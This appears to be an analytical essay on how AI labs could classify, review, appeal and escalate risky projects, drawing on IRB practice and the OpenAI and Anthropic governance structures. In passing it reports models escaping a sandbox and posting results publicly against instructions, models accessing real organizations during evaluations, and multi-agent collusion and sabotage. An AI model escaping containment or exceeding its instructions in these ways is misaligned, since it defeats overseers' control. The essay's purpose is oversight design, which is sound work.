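The United States has a national review process for some research on children. A local board can refer a study that HHS would fund to the Secretary of HHS if the risks exceed what the board may approve for children and the study could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The Secretary consults a panel of experts and invites public comment before deciding. In 2002, for instance, HHS asked for comments on a trial of smallpox vaccine in children aged two to five. Boards have rarely used this process since HHS adopted the rule in 1983.

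Only the board can start this referral, so a researcher who disagrees with the board can't use it as an appeal. An AI lab could copy this procedure for projects that its reviewers think valuable but too dangerous to approve on their own authority, such as a study that deliberately gives a model a new biological ability. But the national procedure is slow and public, and a lab would rarely want to publish the details of such a project for comment.

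### Whether appeals improve decisions

The best argument for appeals is that a refusal can be bad luck. Six of the 15 UK committees that considered the herbal medicine trial gave it an unfavorable opinion. After a refusal from one of those six, an appeal to a committee picked at random from the other 14 would have had a 64% chance (9 in 14) of avoiding a second refusal.

But the second committee would have had no better information than the first, so its decision would also have been partly luck. And because researchers appeal only when they lose, appeals would make the system much more lenient even though nobody had learned anything new about the trial. If every refused applicant appealed, the share refused twice would be 6/15 × 5/14, or about 14%, compared with 40% refused without appeals.

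When a committee reviewing a medical study is too lenient, no one appeals on the patients' behalf. Future participants usually don't know about the study while it is under review. A patient who is later harmed can complain, and the committee may then stop the study. An AI lab has the same gap, since the outsiders a model might hurt have no representative at the meeting, and only the lab's own employees could object in time.

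Appeals have benefits beyond the individual case. A board has more reason to explain its decisions carefully if it knows another body may read its reasons, and a lab could add each decision to its precedent file. A team with a fair way to challenge a decision also has less reason to misdescribe its next project. But appeals take reviewers away from other projects. They can also lead the original reviewers to clear doubtful projects to avoid being reversed, if management counts every successful appeal against them.

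These arguments favor allowing appeals but making them harder to win than the original review. A new panel should ask whether the first one got a fact wrong or misapplied the rule. If it simply reassesses the risk from scratch, the team gets a second chance to win a favorable decision by luck.

### Who holds the powers at OpenAI and Anthropic

The labs' published policies mostly concern models, training runs and deployments, but they show who makes the final decisions. OpenAI's main internal review body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety policy.

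| Power | US ethics boards | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | The institution, usually through its board or the board's staff | The Safety Advisory Group, when coverage is unclear | The Responsible Scaling Officer, when the policy needs interpretation |
| Approve | The board, or one reviewer for expedited studies | Company leadership | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
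| Stop | The board or the institution's officials | Staff who respond to alerts, and company leadership | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Overrule | Officials can reverse an approval but not a refusal | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees leadership | The board of directors, through its authority over the CEO |

The largest difference, shown in the last row, is that officials above an IRB cannot overrule its refusal, while OpenAI's leaders can reject their reviewers' recommendations, whether they favor approval or refusal.

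Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend a deployment or ask for more evidence that the safeguards work. If it finds them inadequate, it can recommend stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions. The company wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is sensible when a small change would remove the danger, but it could discourage the group from advising leaders to abandon a deployment.

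*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, argues that reviewers need more than the power to advise. It proposes that risky deployments require agreement from four separate groups, each of which could also halt work in an emergency. It cites the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, and the decision-makers were under political pressure. The commentary concedes that reviewers with a veto should still leave reasonable judgments to leadership rather than block every decision they disagree with.

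The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the company's leaders. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. Not For Private Gain argues that the nonprofit kept total control only over safety and security decisions after the restructuring, so it must ultimately answer for the July incident. The committee's part-time directors can halt a release that they know is coming, but they are much less likely to know about a particular evaluation on a particular weekend.

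Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tightened its safety standards. The company told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

### OpenAI's vetoes over training runs

In guidelines dated September 28, OpenAI proposed giving some reviewers more than an advisory role. The guidelines concern safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

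The procedure starts with the training team's written case. Someone other than the author then writes a dissent report, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines. The dissenter looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Because disagreeing is part of the dissenter's job, it doesn't take unusual courage.

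The case then goes to several senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. Two of these three hold research posts, so in a majority vote they could overrule the head of safety. With individual vetoes, the head of safety can stop the run alone. But all three are executives of the same company, and the head of safety's veto offers little protection if the CEO can override it or replace the person who used it.

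OpenAI also wants the leaders of a training run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that this would form part of their performance reviews. That would give them a personal reason to take the dissent report seriously. It could also give them a reason to avoid classifying a borderline event as an incident, so the lab would need someone else to make that decision.

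The guidelines treat the power to stop separately. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically. Under the August rules, staff had to pause the activity themselves if they couldn't dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aimed to issue the alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so a dangerous activity could continue for an hour. For comparison, the agents in the weekend attack on Hugging Face averaged about 350 actions an hour if the attack lasted 48 hours.

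An automatic pause works even if everyone is asleep, but it happens only if no one acknowledges the alert. An engineer could acknowledge the alert without investigating it, and the run would continue. A lab could combine the two rules by pausing the run automatically unless someone records, within the time limit, why the alert is false.

One discovery, such as a flaw in a shared sandbox, can also undermine the safety cases for many runs. According to 卜, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing all the affected runs at once. It also wants to give the Safety and Security Committee access to the safety cases and let auditors see enough to check them. OpenAI was still implementing these recommendations when it published them. On the day the guidelines appeared in the Chinese press, IT之家 reported that OpenAI had paused training of its newest model after reports of agents gaining access to sensitive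 areas and behaving unexpectedly. The company was evidently willing to stop an important run, but this doesn't show that a reviewer could have stopped it against the leaders' wishes.

### Anthropic's approvals

At Anthropic, subject experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect some of the directors, of their decision.

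If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic might argue, for example, that its model adds little danger because other companies already offer similar ones. Requiring extra approval makes sense here because a company can almost always find a competitor whose conduct makes its own look acceptable.

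However, the policy doesn't assign the board or the Trust to decide whether the argument plays a "major role", and it leaves judgment calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is one of the two people who would lose their sole authority, and may therefore decide whether they lose it. A lab can avoid this by letting the higher body take any case it wants to hear.

Anthropic must commission an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide alone that too much is missing. The Trust can also request an external review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't block a model. Anthropic intends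 their views to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, which gives the company a reputational reason to listen.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, when a model reached an alert threshold, the company would draw up a response plan and submit it for approval to the appropriate internal governance bodies, including its AGI Safety Council. The framework gave reviewers no way to appeal a council's decision.

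### What happens to employees who object

Both companies' policies give employees a way to report a team that ignores the rules. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company is applying it. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. This lets employees outside the project check whether leaders followed the group's advice.

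Anthropic's procedure is more detailed. Staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously, and they don't have to report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The alternative recipients include at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must investigate promptly and protect the person who reported. The board receives quarterly updates on all noncompliance reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, which means many people could notice if a Risk Report doesn't match what they see at work.

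These procedures deal with broken rules. They help less when everyone has followed the rules but an engineer still thinks a project belongs in intensive review, so the lab also needs an ordinary way for engineers to object without accusing a colleague of misconduct.

Written protections may also fail to convince people that it is safe to speak. After OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni report that the firings and the messages about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They say staff could previously disagree openly and consult independent safety organizations, but now had to guess what might get them dismissed.

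Their letter gives one side of a disputed dismissal and can't establish how many employees were afraid. But the point about guessing applies whoever was right. A reviewer who doesn't know whether an objection could end their career will object less often, and the lab will see only few objections. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases program, so colleagues could easily have drawn conclusions about that kind of work, whether or not it was related to the dismissal.

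### Disputes with outside assessors

Outside assessors depend on the company for access but not for promotion. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work within the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to examine how well the company's internal tests capture behaviors such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

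An assessor and the company may disagree about whether a finding is correct, or about whether the assessor may publish it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover oversight, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, and periods of confidentiality before publication. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it cannot do so just because a finding is unfavorable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

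A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim, but it can publish that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

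Neither side can overrule the other under these terms. OpenAI controls its confidential information, but Apollo can tell readers that something is missing. A lab could use the same idea internally by keeping a reviewer's written objection in the project's record when executives overrule the reviewer, so that later reviewers and the board would see it.

Critics think the assessors have too little access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the program falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. The terms mainly cover what assessors can see and publish. An assessor who found a serious problem in a training run would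 still need to persuade someone at OpenAI to stop it.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review avoids some of these disputes because it doesn't start with a verdict. It covers risks to society, which IRBs mostly have to ignore. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with a large grant program for AI research.

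Researchers who apply for a grant write a statement about the harm their project could do to society or to particular groups, and commit to ways of reducing it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and discusses it with them. If someone could turn the technique into a weapon, for example, the panel may ask for a better answer about dual use. The researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process.

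In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers (about 15 of 26; 95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. The people who designed the review collected these self-reports, and a changed design is not necessarily a safer one. Still, this is more direct evidence of an effect on projects than most studies of ethics boards provide, because those studies mainly compare the boards' decisions.

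A lab could withhold a team's full allocation of computing time, as Stanford withholds the grant, until the team and the reviewers agree on the main risks and what to do about them. Many disagreements would then end in a change to the project, such as cutting off the agent's download service, so the team would have no refusal to appeal.

Dialogue works best while the team can still change its plans easily. It would work badly for an agent that is already misbehaving, because someone has to stop the agent before discussing it. Dialogue can also go on indefinitely. An academic can usually wait another month for a grant, but a product team will complain to its vice president after a week. The lab would still need someone to make the decision when the two sides can't agree.

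### Making it easier to escalate than to appeal

One way to settle these disputes is to make it easier to increase scrutiny than to reduce it. A single qualified reviewer's objection could send a project to intensive review. A team that wanted less scrutiny would have to convince a panel of three people who took no part in the original decision, and the panel would have to give its reasons in writing. Other employees could bring a concern to any reviewer, who would have to adopt it or explain in writing why not.

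The earlier example of 200 projects gives a rough idea of how appeals would work. The broad rule escalates 38 harmless projects and nine dangerous ones. Suppose all 47 teams appeal, and each panel member correctly recognizes a harmless project 90% of the time and mistakes a dangerous one for harmless 20% of the time, independently of the other members.

| Who must agree to grant the appeal | Harmless projects released, out of 38 | Dangerous projects released, out of 9 |
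|---|---|---|
| One person, deciding alone | 34.2 | 1.8 |
| Two of three panel members | 36.9 | 0.9 |
| All three panel members | 27.7 | 0.07 |

If each dangerous project would cause $20 million of harm and review prevents half of that, a panel that decides by majority saves about $3.8 million on reviews but allows $9.4 million of additional harm. A panel that must be unanimous saves $2.8 million and allows about $0.7 million of additional harm. Hearing 47 appeals would cost about $0.3 million if each took three reviewers one day, which would leave the unanimous panel with a net benefit of about $1.8 million.

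The unanimous panel is worthwhile only if it releases no more than about 3% of the dangerous projects, and three members who always made the same mistakes would release 20%. Like paired reviewers, the members therefore need different expertise and should reach their views separately. They should state in writing which fact the first reviewer got wrong or which rule they misread, so that an auditor can check it.

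Objections can be worth their cost even if most are unnecessary. Suppose the lab uses the narrow rule, which leaves three dangerous projects and 180.5 harmless ones on the light track. Five reviewers check these projects, and each independently objects to 20% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they would catch two of the three dangerous projects and escalate about 17 harmless ones. The lab's total cost, including the cost of the longer queue, would fall from about $132 million to about $120 million.

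### Obstruction, delay and control of the reviewers

If each of the five reviewers objected to 5% of the harmless projects instead of 2%, they would escalate 41 of them. The lab would then need 59 intensive reviews a year from a panel that can complete 50, and the backlog would grow by nine reviews a year. Slightly more cautious reviewers could therefore bring the lab's research to a standstill, and so could one reviewer who opposed the company's direction and objected to everything.

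The lab can address this by requiring each objection to name a specific fact and explain how it could lead to harm. The intensive reviewers can check a claim like "The agent can reach the internet through the download service" on the first morning, and if it's false and they see no other problem, they can end the review that day. Once they have answered an objection, nobody should be able to raise it again unless the facts change. The lab can't solve the problem by punishing reviewers whose objections turn out to be wrong, because in the first version of the example, objections saved money even though about nine in ten were to harmless projects. If sound objections still exceed the panel's capacity, the lab needs more reviewers.

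Appeals also cause delay, but few teams would bother to appeal if the queue were as short as it was with two review panels. With one panel and a 16-week queue, nearly every team would appeal, and the same overloaded reviewers would hear the appeals. A lab could give the appeal panel three working days to decide and keep the project in intensive review if the panel misses that deadline, so that a team can't win just because the panel was busy.

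The hardest problem is that executives control the reviewers' jobs. They can appoint lenient reviewers, choose who hears an appeal, or pass over a reviewer who objects too often. Choosing the panel by lot from a standing list would prevent an executive from picking its members for a particular case. Excluding anyone who reports to the project's own managers would also help. Neither measure protects a reviewer from dismissal, so a body outside management, such as a board committee, should have to approve any decision to remove one.

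Executives could also have the same limited power as university officials, who can block an approved study but can't start a refused one. The rule is simple, and US institutions have worked under it for decades. But a wrong refusal could do harm at a lab, such as by delaying an urgent fix for a security flaw. A few reviewers would also gain the final say over the company's research without answering for its results.

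If a board committee could release a refused project, that would meet this objection without giving the power to the executive who wants the launch. Anthropic's rule for arguments based on competitors already requires its board and Trust to explicitly approve certain decisions. The committee would need to read the reviewer's reasons for refusing, in the reviewer's own words, and decide before the project starts. Because it would see every such request, it could notice if most came from the same executive in the weeks before a launch.

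## A complete triage rule applied to eight projects

The rule below is an illustration, not any lab's policy. It is written for the lab in the opening example, which has six safety reviewers and forty new projects a month. The rule's numbers are starting guesses.

The intake form has to be short. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *QB4AIRA*, condensed five risk frameworks into a bank of 293 questions and used it to interview the teams behind eight AI projects at a national research organization. Each interview lasted about 1.5 hours and involved three to seven people, so it took about 4.5 to 10.5 hours of staff time. Interviews like these for forty projects a month would take 180 to 420 staff hours before anyone knew which projects deserved the attention. Interviewees found the questions useful but said some did not fit their projects' stage. The form here has seven questions, and the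 first is about the project's stage.

### The rule

1. Submission. Register every workload before it gets computing time or tools. The lab's systems fill in what they can, and the team answers the rest.
   - Is this training, evaluation, internal use or a release?
   - Which model does it use, and has the lab released or intensively reviewed that model?
   - What can the model reach, including through other services?
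   - How many agents work together, and for how long without a person approving their steps?
   - Has anyone removed safeguards or monitoring, or trained the model to misbehave?
   - Does the work involve hacking, or dangerous biology or chemistry?
   - Will model weights leave the lab?
2. Hard triggers. Any one of these sends the project to intensive review.
   - Reach: an unreleased model can reach the internet or a service that other teams use.
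   - Training: the run could produce a model stronger than any that has had an intensive review.
   - Autonomy: a model that can execute code works for more than eight hours, or in a team of more than ten agents, with nobody approving its steps.
   - Safeguards: a model that lacks its usual safeguards, or that the team trains to misbehave, has tools or a network route.
   - Subject: the work involves hacking, or dangerous biology or chemistry.
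   - Release: model weights leave the lab.
3. Judgment questions. Could a mistake by the model seriously hurt someone or cost them money? Does the project come close to several triggers at once? Is it unlike anything reviewers have examined? A "yes" means at least a single-reviewer check.
4. Unknown answers. Treat a blank or "don't know" as the answer that leads to the higher level.
5. Repeats. A workload that matches an intensively reviewed one in model, kind of task, tools and access gets a single-reviewer check.
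6. Changes. Answer the form again after any change of model, tools, access, safeguards or supervision, after further training, after a new finding about the model or a serious alert, and every three months. Until someone has classified a planned change, the project keeps its old setup. After a serious alert, it stops.
7. Audit. Each month, an auditor reclassifies five random light-track projects from the form and the access logs, without seeing the original decision.
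8. Objections and appeals. Any reviewer can escalate a project by naming a specific fact and the harm it could lead to. A team can appeal to three uninvolved reviewers, who have three working days. They must agree unanimously that the first decision got a fact wrong or misread the rule. Until they do, the project stays at the higher level.

| Level | Who decides | Deadline | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
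| Registration | The duty reviewer | 1 working day | Confirm or escalate |
| Single-reviewer check | One reviewer, chosen at random | 3 working days | Approve, attach conditions or escalate |
| Intensive review | Three reviewers with different expertise | 10 working days, or 20 under the training trigger | Approve, attach conditions or refuse |

If reviewers miss a deadline, the project waits. The duty reviewer can pause any running project, and only the board's safety committee can release a project that reviewers have refused.

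### The eight projects

| Project | Answers that decide it | First classification |
|---|---|---|
| A new export button for a released chatbot | "No" to every trigger and judgment question | Registration |
| A released model fine-tuned to draft customer-support replies | No trigger, but a wrong reply could cost a customer money | Single-reviewer check |
| Interpretability work (the study of a model's internal workings) on a small open model | No tools, no network, nothing hazardous | Registration |
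| A coding evaluation of an unreleased model with tools | "Don't know" whether the model can reach the internet | Intensive review |
| The lab's largest reinforcement learning run so far | It could produce the lab's strongest model | Intensive review |
| A small model trained to hide its mistakes, for research | Trained to misbehave, and the form lists a shared drive | Intensive review |
| A fine-tune on hazardous biology data | Dangerous biology | Intensive review |
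| 200 agents doing research unattended for three days | More than ten agents and more than eight hours | Intensive review |

The coding evaluation's sandbox has no direct internet connection, but the model downloads software packages from a server that another team runs, and nobody on the evaluation team knows where that server forwards requests. That "don't know" counts as a "yes", even though the project would look routine on a list of project types. Reviewers may find on the first morning that the server forwards nothing, in which case they will have lost little time.

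They have good reason to look. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models accessed real organizations during evaluations. The long-running model that OpenAI took down for further testing had escaped its sandbox during an internal evaluation and posted its results on a public site, despite instructions to post them only within the company.

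The reinforcement learning run needs the longest review because its reviewers have the most to read. OpenAI's guidelines for such runs ask for a safety case that covers three layers: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the training team looks for flawed tasks that a model could exploit for a high score, and tracks whether the model recognizes tests and adjusts its behavior. For containment, testers keep attacking the sandbox, and the company stores agents' records in a form nobody can alter.

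*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a case with a few dozen separate claims and a couple of pages of argument for each of nine ways the model might cause harm. A safeguards report that Anthropic discussed in August 2026 ran to 186 pages, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A reviewer who can properly check 20 pages a day would need more than nine days for it, so the illustration allows three reviewers two weeks to review the run. They might approve only a smaller run at first. OpenAI used smaller-scale training to assess the model's behavior and test its safeguards while its largest planned run was on hold.

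The biology fine-tune goes to intensive review even though it runs offline and has no tools, because the finished model could give someone dangerous information. Reviewers would ask who can copy the weights and whether the team could answer its scientific question with less dangerous data.

The agent team closely resembles one used in a real Anthropic experiment. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed every action offline.

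This experiment would meet the autonomy trigger on both counts, since the classifier is not a person. Its careful controls should not exempt it, because a team can describe its controls as careful and still be wrong. The July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Groups of agents can also fail in ways that tests of a single agent would miss. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of its own agents, and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to harmful results.

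Good controls make the review easier. In Martin's experiment, all traffic between the sandboxes and the outside passed through one gateway, so reviewers would know where to start. If they approved the setup, a later run on another theorem with the same model, tools and access would need only a single-reviewer check.

### A project that moves up and a project that appeals

The customer-support model starts with limited powers. It reads order records and drafts replies, and a support worker approves each reply. A reviewer spends a day on the project and approves it on condition that the team hides customers' card numbers from the model.

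Three weeks later, the team asks to switch to an unreleased model that handles complaints better. The team sees this as a routine upgrade because the task, tools and support workers stay the same. The lab's access system detects the request and sends the form back, and the answer about the model is now different. Because of the new answer, and because other teams also use the order database, the reach trigger now applies. The switch matters because models in development may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out.

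The support service keeps running on the old model while three reviewers spend a week on the new one. They approve the switch but give the new model a nightly copy of the order records instead of a live connection until its safety tests are complete.

One project trains a small model that hides its mistakes, which colleagues need for testing lie detectors. The form lists a shared storage drive, which the duty reviewer counts as a network route, so the safeguards trigger applies. The team appeals, explaining that it disconnected the drive before training began. Three uninvolved reviewers separately check the machine's configuration and logs, and each confirms this. The project moves down to a single-reviewer check.

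If the team had argued only that such a small model is harmless, the panel would have had to reject the argument, because the team would not have shown that a fact was wrong or that the rule was misread.

The single reviewer then notices a danger that no trigger covers. If the model's deceptive transcripts got into the lab's general training data, another model might learn from them. The reviewer requires the team to label the transcripts and store them where the data collectors cannot pick them up. The appeal and the check take four reviewer days, compared with 15 for an intensive review.

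### A case the rule handles badly

The interpretability project gets the lightest treatment, which is reasonable on the day it starts. Six weeks later, the team finds a small edit that stops the open model from refusing harmful requests. The same edit works on much larger open models, and the team writes a paper.

The team has learned something new about the model and removed a safeguard, so it has to fill in the form again. But the project meets no trigger and stays on the light track, because the model still has no tools or network route and the release trigger covers weights but not methods. A random audit would find that the duty reviewer had applied the rule correctly. Yet anyone with a copy of an open model could use the published edit, and nobody could take it back. The Common Rule has the same gap, since under it boards should not consider the long-range effects of the knowledge research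 produces.

The obvious amendment, a seventh trigger for projects whose results could help outsiders misuse a model, could require more reviewer time than the lab has. Researchers rarely know their results in advance, and an honest "don't know" counts as a "yes". If twelve light-track projects a month planned to publish something, the new trigger could add twelve intensive reviews. Those would take 180 reviewer days, and the lab has only 120 a month in total.

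Classifying these projects again when the team has a draft would take less reviewer time. One reviewer could read each paper in a day, for a total of 12 days a month. If one of the twelve needed an intensive review, the total would be 27 days. Every paper would also wait up to three working days. A less visible drawback is that reviewers might hold back findings that other developers need to repair their models, and it is often hard to tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a paper. The draft check is probably still worth having, but a named person should be able to decide to share a finding privately with other developers first.

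### Reviewer days needed and available

Six reviewers working 20 days a month provide 120 reviewer days. Suppose three of the month's other 32 projects need intensive review, nine need a single-reviewer check and 20 need only registration.

| Work | Reviewer days |
|---|---|
| Coding evaluation, biology fine-tune and agent team, at 15 days each | 45 |
| Largest reinforcement learning run | 30 |
| Customer-support model: first check and later intensive review | 16 |
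| Model that hides its mistakes: appeal and single-reviewer check | 4 |
| The other 32 projects | 54 |
| Forty intake forms, at half an hour each | 2.5 |
| Five audits, at three hours each | 1.9 |
| Total | about 153 |

The lab needs 28% more reviewer time than it has, so the backlog would grow by slightly more than two intensive reviews a month. Few months would include a record training run, but the total would still be about 123 days without one. If two of the three intensive reviews among the other projects turned out to be repeats, the rule for repeats would save 28 days and bring the total, including the training run, to about 125.

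The lab could also hire more reviewers. If every month looked like this one, nine reviewers would be busy 85% of the time. In the earlier queue model, extended to three panels, a project would wait about 12 days before a one-week review began, so the lab would usually miss its deadline of ten working days. Twelve reviewers would be busy 64% of the time, and the wait would be less than two days. The six extra reviewers would cost $3 million a year at the earlier rate. If they also checked draft papers, the twelve reviewers would be busy 75% of the time and the wait would rise to about three and a half days, which still meets the deadline.

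A lab that didn't want to pay for this would have to loosen a trigger, for example by raising the limit for unattended work from eight hours to 24. That may be defensible, but the lab should make the change openly and record which projects would no longer get an intensive review.

### How an outsider could judge the rule

An outsider first needs to see the rule. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues that OpenAI could follow its review process perfectly and the public would still learn nothing, because the company had not published the standard it was applying. It calls on companies to publish their criteria before they decide. Staff can already read the rule, so a lab has little reason to fear that publishing the trigger would help them evade it.

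The lab could then publish six figures. The test-case result below is invented, and the others follow from the example month.

| Measure | Example month | What a reassuring figure could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of projects escalated to intensive review | 8 of 40 (20%) | A low share may come from a rule that misses dangers |
| Misclassified projects found by audit | 0 of 5 | The auditor checked too few projects |
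| Agreement between reviewers on test cases | 17 of 20 (85%) | The cases were easy, or the reviewers made the same mistakes |
| Time to decision | Median of one working day | The dangerous projects waited much longer |
| Appeals granted | 1 of 1 | One case is too few to interpret |
| Incidents traced to light-track projects | 0 | Nobody detected the incidents or traced them correctly |

A low share of escalated projects may mean that the lab's work is safe or that the rule misses dangerous projects. The share also depends on how the lab counts projects. If it had registered 20 more button changes as separate projects, the share would have fallen from 20% to 13% with no change in risk. An outsider could learn more by writing ten descriptions of dangerous projects and asking the lab to triage them under ordinary-looking names. If the share falls but the rule still catches nearly all of the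 planted projects, the lab's real work has probably become safer.

Five clean audits are weak evidence, since up to 45% of light-track projects could still be misclassified at 95% confidence. A year of clean audits, 60 in all, would lower that limit to about 5%. But audits measure mistakes in applying the rule, so even a perfect record would not reveal the problem with the interpretability paper. A rise in the number of mistakes found might also be a good sign, if the lab has hired a better auditor.

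Reviewers can easily reach 85% agreement if most of the test cases are as simple as export buttons. An outsider should ask for kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and should preferably choose the cases. An independent panel should work out the answers to a few of them in advance.

The median time to decision is the easiest of the six to misread. In the example month, 22 of the 40 projects needed only registration, so the median would be one day even if every intensive review took half a year. The lab should report each level separately and measure the time from submission to permission to start. Very fast intensive reviews are also a warning sign, because reviewers may be clearing a backlog by reading less.

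Panels may grant many appeals because the first reviewers were careless or because executives are putting pressure on the panel. They may grant few because the first decisions were sound or because the panel is reluctant to embarrass colleagues. A lack of appeals and objections is also weak evidence that staff are satisfied, since they may be afraid to speak, as Korbak and colleagues said of their former colleagues at OpenAI. An anonymous staff survey run by someone outside the company would help distinguish between these explanations.

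Incidents matter most, but they are rare. Even at the one-in-a-thousand accident rate used earlier, this lab's 384 light-track projects a year would have a 68% chance of producing no serious accident in that year. A lab that monitors less will also find fewer incidents and look safer. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI says it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, so its incident count would not be comparable with that of a lab that monitors half of its own.

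Outsiders will get some of this information anyway. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list incident reporting among the duties of frontier developers under Californian and EU law. OpenAI's own guidelines call for publishing the conclusions of investigations into serious misalignment incidents, according to 卜. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* explains that California, New York and the EU all expect developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. The six figures would fit well in these risk reports. IAPS notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and an outsider who looked only at public releases would have missed that period.

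The lab would still be supplying its own numbers. Outside ratings already have this weakness. For instance, the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asks companies whether they keep logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, and relies on their answers. An assessor with access to the lab's register and logs could recalculate most of the six figures.

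The lab should record each incident under the review level that applied when the incident began, and the assessor should check the date of each classification. Under the illustrative rule, a serious alert leads to a new classification, which will often move the project to intensive review. If the lab counted incidents by the project's current level, it would count many failures of the light track as failures of intensive review.
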